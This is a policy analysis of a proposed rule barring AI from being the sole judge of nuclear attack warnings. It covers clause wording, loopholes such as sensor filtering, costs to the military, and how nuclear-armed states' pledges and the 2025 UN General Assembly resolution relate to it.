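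If the prohibition uses the word "classify", a sound definition would cover any output that determines whether people treat an object as part of an attack, including a score or an omission. Classifying usually means attaching a label, but software can sort missiles from harmless objects without labelling them. It might give a tracked object a 96 percent chance of being a warhead. If another program forwards everything above 95 percent to the president's conference call, whoever chose that threshold has classified the object in advance. Software that drops an object from the display has also classified it by treating it as harmless.

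The sample clauses refer to an "attack assessment" because a formal statement is easier to identify. But a system could show a leader 200 incoming missiles under the heading "sensor data" without anyone having issued an assessment. Similarly, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some conventional weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The rule could therefore treat any message to national leaders that an attack may be under way as an attack assessment, whatever its title.

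An international text would also have to mention early warning by name. Su and colleagues note that the American definition of NC3 includes situational awareness, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command-and-control systems. A rule on "AI in NC3" might therefore cover a warning radar in the United States but not in China.

The rule needs to specify whether "size" means the number of missiles or warheads, because ten missiles with up to ten warheads each could count as an attack of 10 or of up to 100. It also needs to specify how precise the judgment must be. If a rough judgment is enough, the rule could set ranges, such as fewer than 10 missiles, 10 to 99, or 100 or more, and software could supply the exact figure within that range. Clause B does not mention who launched the attack, so software could still identify the attacker by itself. When a missile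 rises from the open ocean, the attacker's identity could matter as much as the size of the attack.

"Human judgment" is the hardest term to define. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the U.S. military's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop", which covers weapons that require an operator to select and authorize specific targets. Applied to warning, that definition would require only that the process stop until someone acts, and pressing a button would be enough. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses a more demanding phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

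The prohibition could specify what a warning officer must have and do, though no text can dictate what the officer thinks. According to a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, summarized by Su and colleagues, states consider it necessary for an operator to have enough information about the system and its surroundings, and to be able to exercise judgment and interrupt the system. A warning officer would similarly need data for testing the output, information about the software's known faults, and authority to report "no attack" or "cannot tell". The rule could also require the officer to make a rough estimate before seeing the software's count, and to record a reason. Concrete requirements like these might be easier to negotiate than "meaningful human control", which Russia opposes as undefined.

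### Six test cases

The table applies the clauses as worded above, treating Clause C as an addition to Clause B.

| Case | Clause A | Clause B | Clauses B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer confirms a machine's raid count in ten seconds | Unclear: depends on whether confirmation counts as a basis | Permits | Permit, if the separate data were available |
| A filter discards tracks before anyone sees them | Permits | Permits | Permit, unless an assessment follows and the filter is part of the model under review |
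| Two models confirm each other, and an officer passes on the result | Unclear, for the same reason as the ten-second confirmation | Permits | Permit, if the second model's output counts as sensor data |
| Fixed-rule software classifies an attack, and nobody reviews the result | Forbids | Forbids | Forbid |
| Missile defence fires on an automated classification | Permits | Permits | Permit |
| The warning staff are dead or cut off, and software reports an attack | Forbids | Forbids, unless another named officer takes over | Forbid, unless that officer also has separate data |

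Clause C does little to prevent the ten-second confirmation because it requires the officer to have the separate data but not to look at them. If it also required a recorded comparison of the count with those data, confirming the count without one would be a breach. A minimum review time would be cruder, because a fixed delay could waste time in an easy case and still be too short in a hard one. In November 1979, officers noticed the mismatch in less than a minute.

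Whether a clause covers two models that agree depends on small details of its wording. If Clause A forbade relying solely on "an automated system", a military could use two systems and argue that neither was the sole basis. Clause A instead refers to "automated output", which covers any number of programs, so it clearly forbids two models from settling the matter without an officer. Clause C is weaker here because the second model's output has not passed through the first model, even though two models trained on the same simulated attacks could make the same mistake.

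Fixed-rule software reveals another flaw in Clause C. All three clauses stop such software from classifying an attack with nobody reviewing the result. Once an officer is reviewing it, however, a lawyer could argue that a fixed-rule program is not a "model" and that the officer has no right to separate data. A revised clause could close these gaps:

> Clause C, revised: Before making an attack assessment, the officer must compare the automated output with sensor data that no classifying software has selected or labelled, and must record the result.

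None of the clauses applies to missile defence, since firing an interceptor is not an attack assessment, and many drafters would want to leave it out. The Pentagon's directive similarly exempts certain operator-supervised systems from senior review if they protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. However, the defence system's classification could still reach leaders indirectly. If the president hears that interceptors are engaging 40 incoming missiles, that report will have much the same effect as an attack assessment. The rule could therefore state that an interceptor launch is not evidence of an attack.

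Clauses A and B prevent the software from taking over even if the warning staff are dead or cut off. The simplest solution is to list officers at other command posts who would take over in a fixed order. An exception allowing software to take over would be dangerous, because a communications failure could look like the loss of the staff, and the same fault might also produce false data. If nuclear explosions have killed the staff, leaders no longer need software to establish that an attack is under way, though they may still not know its size.

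Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, thinks doubts about America's ability to retaliate could lead it to build its own version of Russia's Perimeter, a "dead hand" system that would retaliate automatically if the leadership were incapacitated. An exception that let software assess attacks when no officer answered would remove one human obstacle to such a system. The rule should at least state that silence from a warning centre never confirms an attack.

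### The filtering loophole

Supporters of the prohibition accept filtering because sensors register far more than people can examine. Saltini says AI could further automate the vetting of possible launches before anyone informs leaders, especially as the volume of sensor data grows. But vetting possible launches means deciding which are not attacks.

Suppose the sensors register 10,000 objects and events in a day and a filter passes ten of them to an officer. The software has then decided the other 9,990 cases by itself. Clauses A and B do not apply to those cases, because nobody makes an attack assessment about them. Clause C might not help either, because if one program filters the data and another classifies what remains, the officer could receive data that bypassed the classifier but had already been filtered.

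Filtering could cause a missed attack by discarding data on real missiles, but it can also cause a false alarm by removing the evidence against one. For example, if a satellite's software reported 200 missiles while three radars detected nothing, a program that combines the sensor data might treat the radars as faulty and leave out their readings. The officer would then see only evidence of an attack, without the kind of conflicting evidence that exposed the false alarm of November 1979.

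Operators could also turn a filter into a classifier without rewriting it, by raising the threshold until only near-certain attacks passed. The software would then have already judged every track on the officer's screen to be almost certainly an attack. Permission to filter is therefore the largest loophole in the prohibition. It affects far more decisions than the other loopholes, and the officer may never know that the software has made them.

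One way to narrow it is to keep the raw data and everything the filter rejects. American warning satellites already send unprocessed data to the ground along with the events they select. The officer would have to be able to open the rejected tracks within seconds to use them during a warning, and investigators would need an archive afterwards. According to Liang, a Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Lawmakers could apply both requirements to warning software.

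Staff could also review a random sample of the rejected tracks, but this would be a slow way to find rare errors. If one rejection in 10,000 is wrong and staff check 100 a day, they would need about 300 days for a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake. They would find some errors sooner by checking the tracks the software was least certain about, but they would miss the errors it made confidently. Samples from ordinary days also contain no attacks, so testers would have to insert simulated missiles to learn how the filter would treat one. That could cause a false alarm, as in November 1979, when a simulated attack reached a live display.

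Showing uncertainty on the officer's screen would help most immediately. The display could read "50 to 210 warheads" instead of "50 warheads", and show that the software had rejected 250 objects as decoys, 160 with low confidence. It could also show which sensors gave conflicting readings. The officer would then know that the count depended heavily on the filter, and could give the president a range instead of a single number.

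These confidence levels would also come from software and may be wrong. Software that was easier to interpret might help officers judge them, but Saltini says making large models interpretable currently makes them perform somewhat worse.

The rule could also limit what a filter may reject, for example by requiring a person to see any object whose predicted path ends on the country's territory. The filter could still remove satellites in stable orbits and natural sources of heat. In a large attack with many decoys, the officer might have to review objects in groups. Software would still predict each object's path, but this is a narrower task than deciding whether the object is a weapon, and the predictions can be checked against the known results of test launches.

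Limiting what the filter may reject and displaying uncertainty would help an officer most during a warning. Retained data would help only if the officer could open it quickly. Sampling would mainly help the people who maintain the filter.

### Existing legal wording

American law has no rule like any of the three clauses. The provision closest in subject is in the defence act for fiscal 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. One of these safeguards is the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This wording protects a human act after the president has decided. It sets no conditions on the warning that led to the decision, so none of the six test cases would clearly violate it.

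Section 1638 mentions early warning only in its "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion. There, lawmakers see opportunities for AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks, which could mean only protecting them from intrusion. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, interprets the policy more broadly. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning while preserving human judgment over critical decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. Under either interpretation, section 1638 does not limit what AI may conclude about an attack.

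The executive branch's pledges go further because they cover informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. The 2022 version promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Trump administration's May 2026 version, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, promises one "in all cases" for "informing and executing" them. The newer wording omits "critical", so it may cover more of the information that reaches the president. It also omits "actions", which makes it harder to identify a particular step that a human must perform. Neither version mentions attack assessment.

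Bills in Congress have mainly addressed the launch of nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill would have barred using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Guerra describes the proposal, by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, as requiring human oversight of all processes that inform a launch, but the funding ban that Su and colleagues quote is narrower. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". When Liang reported on the draft in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass it.

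Drafters could use a funding ban. A law that withheld money from any warning system without access to separate sensor data would apply before the system entered service and would give auditors contracts to examine.

The Pentagon's directive would not apply to a warning centre, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Copying its definitions would also be a mistake. The directive still classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software identifies potential targets, prioritizes them and cues them to an operator, as long as the operator decides which ones to select. An equivalent rule for warning would let software do everything except the final confirmation.

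Other parts of the directive would be more useful. It calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. It also requires another senior review of an autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms or intended environment take it outside what the first review approved. A rule on attack warning needs a similar provision, because a software update could turn a simple filter into a classifier.

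Drafters also have to decide who may suspend the rule. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need. Homeland Security's revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the policy's prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and points to the lack of independent review, public notice or an expiry date. A rule on attack warning could require all three for any waiver, or allow no waivers.

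A directive is also easy to rewrite. President Trump ordered a revision of this one on 5 June 2026, with a 90-day deadline according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

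### What an outsider could check

A foreign government could check whether another state had published the rule, whether it had the force of law and who could waive it. It could also observe many of the other state's satellites and radars, and so judge whether two kinds of sensor were available to confirm an attack. Even a visitor to the warning centre, however, could not tell whether the same program fed an officer's two screens, what the filter discarded or how carefully the officer looked during a real alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control. Clause B would be the easiest to document, with duty rosters and signatures, but these would be easy to fake. Compliance with Clause C would be visible only in the system's wiring, code and logs. A state's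 own auditors, with the necessary clearances, could examine those and replay an old false alarm to see what reached the officer. The independent audits that Kimball proposes could include such tests, but a government would probably publish only a summary, since the details could help an adversary deceive the filter.

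## What the prohibition would cost the military

How much a prohibition would limit a military depends on what the military would do without one. If it plans to keep an officer in charge of every attack assessment anyway, the prohibition would take away little except the option of changing that plan later. American commanders have promised something close to such a plan, but some of the software the Pentagon wants could also run without the officer.

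### What commanders have said

General Anthony Cotton, who then led U.S. Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would enhance decision-making but must never make the decisions. He wanted advanced systems that "inform us faster and more efficiently", partly to handle an overwhelming flow of sensor data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). He also asked for research on how errors might cascade between AI models and on the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. Shanahan shares this worry about AI outside the warning centre.

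A month later, Cotton said he hoped to cut the time he needed to prepare options, once a president had told him what he wanted done, from a couple of hours to a couple of minutes, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He also mentioned saving time on intelligence products and on keeping track of his own forces. None of these tasks involves classifying an attack, so the prohibition would not affect the largest time saving he described.

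Cotton (2025), in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, told a Senate subcommittee that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He repeated the American pledge to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decisions on nuclear use. He divided NC3 into Detect, Decide and Direct, and put attack assessment under Detect. An attack assessment is almost certainly critical to informing a president, so Cotton had arguably promised much of what the prohibition requires, though not that the human would judge independently.

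According to Kimball, Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they make it possible to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. This doesn't contradict Cotton, since AI can be integral to the work and still subordinate to the people in charge of it. But the more a command relies on AI to interpret its data, the more it would have to spend to give an officer evidence that AI has not already interpreted.

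Major General Ty Neuman, who directs planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a 2025 symposium that speed was probably the most critical benefit of AI in NC3. He also insisted on a human in the loop, because nobody can tell from the output whether it is right if the data are corrupted. That reason is a good argument for the stricter version of the prohibition, since an officer who sees only the corrupted data can't tell either. On the same panel, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the audience that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. That assurance leaves open who or what would tell the president that an attack was coming.

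None of these officers addressed a ban on AI as the sole judge of a warning, so their views on it can only be inferred from what they said about AI in general. They would probably accept a rule requiring an officer to make the assessment, but resist one that slowed the delivery of data or kept AI out of sensor fusion. Among retired officers, Shanahan comes closest to addressing the subject, but he doesn't propose the ban.

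### What the Pentagon is buying

The programme closest to attack characterization is new. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals due on 24 September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asks for AI that combines satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software should tell closely spaced objects apart, classify threats and attribute events to particular actors. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and ideally within two. The request does not mention nuclear warning, but a warning centre could use the same functions.

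The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A human on the loop supervises a process that continues unless the human intervenes. If the military used the software for attack warning, the prohibition would forbid the automated workflow. It would probably forbid the human-on-the-loop workflow too, because the software's classification would stand whenever nobody objected in time. The analyst-in-the-loop workflow and the rest of the project could continue.

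The prohibition might require little change, because the software must already give its reasoning, a confidence score and the origin of its data. An officer could use these to see which sensors support an alert. But the Pentagon also hopes the software will find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". An officer could not reproduce such a finding, but could still check whether the satellites and radars had detected the same objects.

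Mixing intelligence reports with sensor data can also lead an officer to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a report that an enemy is preparing for war raises the software's confidence that a track is a missile. An officer who has read the same report might then count it again when forming a judgment. To prevent this, the display would have to show a separate score for the sensor data alone, which is an inexpensive change if engineers make it at the design stage.

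An older project, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, is meant to filter out harmless detections. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply about five real events a month. The software compares features such as motion, speed and altitude, and in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks it cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding a real event. The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations in early 2025, but it is unclear whether that has happened.

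The trial is less conclusive than it sounds. If its tracks had the same mix as the monthly figures, only about 83 were real events. By the 3/N rule, finding no errors in 83 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3.6 percent. The result would be stronger if the developers had added more real launches to the sample.

Accounts of the software differ on what happens to a track it classifies as false. Sodders writes that it will reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that people will never see the rejected tracks. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing it, told C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, that the system would mark a doubtful track and still show it to an operator, who would decide. He said he had "never heard of replacing the human". If Stengel is right, the prohibition would not affect the project. If the software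 does hide rejected tracks, a basic version of the rule would still allow it, but a version that guaranteed officers unfiltered data would require the Space Force to keep those tracks accessible.

The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that processes data from its infrared satellites. A squadron in Colorado accepted the new data processing in September 2025, according to Space Operations Command (2025). An engineer at Raytheon, which worked on a prototype, said in Fox News' *New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster* that the company was building AI into the system, including a kind that compares new data with known patterns. It is not clear whether the accepted version contains that AI. The prohibition would allow that AI as long as an officer still made the assessment.

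The same engineer wanted to break down the "stovepipes" between satellites, radars and ground sites. Merging these separate channels would speed up the work, but in November 1979 officers recognized a false attack because some sensor data reached them through a separate channel. The stricter version of the prohibition would require the military to keep at least one such channel, with its own software and maintenance. This may be the rule's largest engineering expense.

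### The minutes

The Cold War incidents give a rough idea of how long people need to assess a warning: about one minute to notice the mismatch in November 1979, five minutes to assess the Kurile launches, and up to eight to establish that the November warning was false. The table compares these times with Hays's range of warning times for an intercontinental attack. He gives no exact figure for a submarine attack, so the ten-minute figure in the last column is an assumption.

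| Time for human assessment | Share of 30 minutes (land-based missile) | Share of 15 minutes (land-based missile) | Share of 10 minutes (submarine-launched missile, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 27% | 53% | 80% |

Full automation would save less than these shares of the warning time, because officers work while the sensors are still collecting data. At least part of the five-minute Kurile assessment was probably spent waiting to see where the missiles came down. If software would also have needed three of those minutes for tracking, removing the officers would have saved two minutes, which is 7 percent of a 30-minute warning and 20 percent of a 10-minute one.

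Whether two or five minutes matter depends on what leaders could do with them. Suppose a government wants to guarantee its leaders 15 minutes to decide, as Hruby and Miller estimate, and that detection, conference calls and sending orders take another five. A five-minute assessment by an officer brings the total to 25 minutes. If there are at least 25 minutes of warning, leaders get their full 15 minutes. If there are fewer than 20, they don't, even if software classifies the attack instantly. The officer's assessment affects whether they get the full time only if the warning is between 20 and 25 minutes.

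Automating the assessment could let leaders decide sooner, and every extra minute would help. But it would not solve the problem of a submarine attack, where human assessment takes the largest share of the time. In the example, with ten minutes of warning and five taken up by the other steps, instant classification would still leave a president only five minutes to decide. A military that fears such an attack would gain more from command posts and weapons that can survive it.

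The delay would be longer for Russia if its system still warns the leadership automatically, because an officer's judgment would then be a new step. In a report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, quoted by Kimball, Russia stated that human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". The report is a diplomatic text and doesn't show how Russian officers would weigh the delay.

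Evidence about the Chinese military is indirect. None of the procurement requests Singer cites concerns nuclear decisions, so the rule might not disrupt any current plan. However, a request for better warning software might not count as one about nuclear decisions. Chinese planners who worry about missing a real attack would also have reason to resent any delay.

### Staff

The prohibition would require trained assessors at all hours. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and perhaps six once leave and training are included. Three command posts with one assessor on duty at each would need about 18 people. General Anthony Cotton put Strategic Command's workforce at nearly 41,000. American warning centres already have people in these roles, so the rule would mostly prevent the military from cutting their jobs.

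Keeping the operators skilled would be harder than paying them. They see about 217 potential events a day (6,500 a month). If a filter removed 80 percent of the false ones, they would see about 43 a day, with only one real launch every five or six days. They would need more exercises to make up for the lost practice.

Reviewing the tracks the filter rejects could provide some of that practice. The filter would reject about 173 tracks a day, and at one minute each, a person could review them all in just under three hours. This would check the filter's work with little staff time, but it would be too slow to help during an attack. The workload would grow with the number of tracks, and Stengel expects more sensitive sensors to produce more false ones. With ten times as many, a full review would take 29 hours of work a day, and staff would have to review only a sample.

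### Operation after damage

A rule that is easy to follow at a permanent headquarters may be much harder to follow once that headquarters has been attacked. In April 2025 the Space Force accepted new mobile ground stations for missile warning, which replace 1960s-era systems and are supposed to keep working in degraded conditions, according to Space Systems Command (2025). A basic version of the prohibition would require a qualified assessor in the crew of any station that might have to report an attack on its own. This would require more training and perhaps a larger crew, but the station could still operate.

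Requiring separate sensor data would burden the military more. If a mobile station lost contact with every radar but still received satellite data, its officer could not make the comparison the rule requires. The officer might have to report "cannot tell" while the software displayed a precise count of incoming missiles.

Losing the software's count of incoming missiles because nobody could confirm it would matter most if a second wave followed the first. Leaders would already know they were at war, but they might have to decide whether to use their remaining weapons before losing them, and a military could reasonably want even an unconfirmed count. The rule could let an officer forward the count with a clear statement that nobody had been able to check it. But that would weaken the protection when false data are most likely, because damaged equipment and broken connections can produce them.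 This cost is therefore the hardest to remove by careful drafting.

### Missile defence

Automation is furthest advanced in plans for missile defence, above all for Golden Dome, the American missile shield. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes him and explains that the system would have to assign interceptors and decide which apparent launches were decoys or debris within seconds, leaving no time for a human to decide on each shot.

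The military has not yet built this system. Twelve companies have contracts to prototype space-based interceptors, and the Space Force hopes to demonstrate them as part of Golden Dome by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). Guetlein will not seek production until tests show that they are effective and affordable. Companies are also adding AI to existing kinds of defence. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) mentions partnerships between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian, and between BAE and Scale AI. It adds that interceptors are scarce, so operators must decide quickly where to use them.

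A prohibition limited to attack assessments would let all these systems fire on an automated classification. Extending it to missile defence would greatly weaken that defence. Some of the space-based interceptors are meant to hit a missile while its motor is still burning, which lasts only the first few minutes of flight. A five-minute human assessment could take up that whole period, so the extended rule would in effect forbid interception at this stage.

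Even the limited rule would burden the military, which would have to keep the defence system's conclusions separate from the attack assessment. NORAD both assesses attacks and helps defend against them. Its deputy director of operations, Major General Mark Piper, wants an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds instead of isolated systems that wait for human decisions, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Such a network would give NORAD a machine's count of the attack long before its officers had finished their own. Officers would be under pressure to adopt the machine's count, and commanders to pass it on.

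Interception would also make it harder to judge the size of an attack. Suppose an enemy launches 40 missiles and the defence software reports that it has destroyed 35. The president will want to know how many are still coming, and that depends on an automated estimate of what the interceptors hit. An officer could confirm the 40 launches against satellite and radar data, and report the 35 interceptions separately as the software's unconfirmed estimate. That would comply with the rule and let the defence keep firing.

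### Freedom to automate later

A permanent rule adopted now could govern warning systems that nobody has yet designed. Military equipment can stay in use for decades. The mobile stations that the Space Force accepted in 2025 replaced systems from the 1960s, and Cotton expects the next land-based missile to serve until at least 2080. Commanders would have good reason to dislike such a rule, particularly if AI became better than officers at judging an attack. The Defense Innovation Unit has kept the choice open by asking for software that can work with or without an analyst.

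The military could still test how good the software was under the prohibition. Engineers could run a classifier alongside the officers, hide its results until the officers had reached their own conclusions, and compare the two over several years. The Defense Innovation Unit already wants its system to store multi-year data for later analysis. If the classifier proved better than the officers on false alarms and simulated attacks, the military could use the evidence to ask lawmakers to change the rule.

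The military could no longer make AI the sole judge of an attack warning on its own authority. It would first have to persuade lawmakers, which would take time. If a rival automated its warning system first, commanders might regard that delay as dangerous. But a rival's faster assessment would not by itself shorten its missiles' flight time or the warning American sensors gave. The pressure to follow would come mostly from fear of falling behind, unless the rival also gained the ability to strike sooner or with less warning.

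## Which states might accept it

A government considering a ban on AI as the sole judge of an attack warning would weigh the military drawbacks, how far the ban goes beyond its existing promises, and whether its rivals would accept the same limit. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, but none of the pledges it lists mentions attack assessment. The American, British and French pledges come closest to doing so, but all three governments voted against the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

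### How far the pledges reach

The pledges would apply differently if software alone concluded that 200 missiles were coming and the president, on hearing this, freely decided to retaliate. A human would have decided to use nuclear weapons without anyone having judged whether the warning was true.

| State | Most relevant wording | Would this case break the pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) | Probably |
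| Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (August 2022) | Probably, if the assessment counts as critical |
| Pakistan | Endorsed similar "informing and executing" wording in a 2024 summit document | Probably, but the document is not a statement about Pakistan's own forces |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear |
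| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (February 2026) | Probably not |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) and over "all relevant weapons systems" (November 2025) | No |

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human "control and involvement" in "informing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" probably extends the promise to attack assessment, but "involvement" requires little, since an officer who merely forwards the software's result is involved.

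In its report for the 2026 review conference, the Trump administration kept the word "informing" in the American pledge and dropped the limit to critical actions. About six months earlier, it had reversed the American vote on military AI at the United Nations. Since the administration kept the pledge even after that reversal, the Pentagon can probably accept it.

France also referred to the 2022 commitment in its 2026 report, but under a section on "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". French officials may therefore see it mainly as a promise about launching weapons. Britain has made two promises that lead to different results in the hypothetical case. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, it promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems. A prime minister who acted on a machine's false warning would still be exercising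 political control. The joint paper, two months later, would probably also require a person to take part in judging the warning.

Xi and Biden affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's arms control white paper of November 2025 also covers weapons systems, but a warning radar isn't a weapon. The stated purpose is "to prevent unauthorized actions", so the wording guards against a system or crew that acts without orders. It does little to stop a leader from ordering a launch because of a false alarm, since that launch would be authorized.

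Russia's 2026 wording could reach further, since early warning arguably belongs to "the field of nuclear weapons" and the ban is about human judgment. However, the only form of control it specifies is "strict oversight" by Russia's highest military and political leaders, who receive warnings but do not produce them. Russia could let software classify an attack and still claim that human judgment was decisive because the president made the final decision. The available English text is an unofficial machine translation, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

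India's statements became narrower during 2026. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, which might include decisions about alert levels. In October Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told a General Assembly committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari also said AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but did not address early warning in the remarks quoted.

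Pakistan has told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and wants every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle. That principle by itself would allow AI to be the sole judge of a warning. But Pakistan, like the United States, Britain and France, has also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The Blueprint repeats the "informing and executing" wording, so Pakistan has accepted language that arguably covers warning.

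The Arms Control Association's survey has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly explain who would assess a warning before it used them. The best public evidence of either country's position is how it votes.

### What the General Assembly asked for

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, on a proposal from Mexico. Its full text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that states what the Assembly wants done:

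1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They should also explain how they put this into practice, voluntarily and without harming national security.
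3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on the subject.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next annual session.

Despite the verb "demands", a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not legally bind states.

The resolution does not mention early warning or attack assessment. Its demand for human control would cover warning systems under the American definition of nuclear command, control and communications, but might not under the narrower Chinese usage. Even under the American definition, staff could meet the demand by monitoring a classifier and keeping the power to switch it off, without judging any warning themselves.

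The phrase "autonomously initiate decisions" is more promising for supporters of the ban. An automated report of 200 missiles would start the conference calls that lead to a presidential decision, so a lawyer could argue that the software had initiated that decision. But a government could answer that only the president initiates a decision and the software merely supplied information. A successor resolution could settle the point by adding that software may not determine by itself whether an attack is under way or how large it is.

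In the preamble, the Assembly comes closer to the concerns of the ban's supporters, warning of hallucinations, automation bias, misleading outputs and "distortions in decision-making environments". These are reasons to restrict AI before a launch decision, but the Assembly set no rule about who assesses an attack.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, write that all nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained. That means China abstained,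 and so did India and Pakistan if "nuclear weapons states" covers all nine nuclear-armed states.

Mexico had already softened the draft to win support. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations disarmament committee's session, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that nuclear-weapon states had still rejected it. If so, weaker wording alone will not persuade these states to support a General Assembly text.

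Some other delegations had more specific reservations. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text did not address the particular problems of human control in the nuclear field and could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Switzerland also abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical failures, partly because the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. A rule limited to attack assessment would meet some of these concerns, because it would name one task that requires human control and still allow the use of AI to help prevent a false alarm.

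At that session, the American delegate referred the committee to a joint explanation of votes on a number of nuclear weapons resolutions rather than separately explaining the vote on AI in nuclear command. France had delivered the joint explanation the previous Friday for itself, Britain and the United States. All three countries have pledged human control, so a vote against the resolution does not mean they reject the principle. The resolution's preamble takes note of the Franco-British pledge and quotes it.

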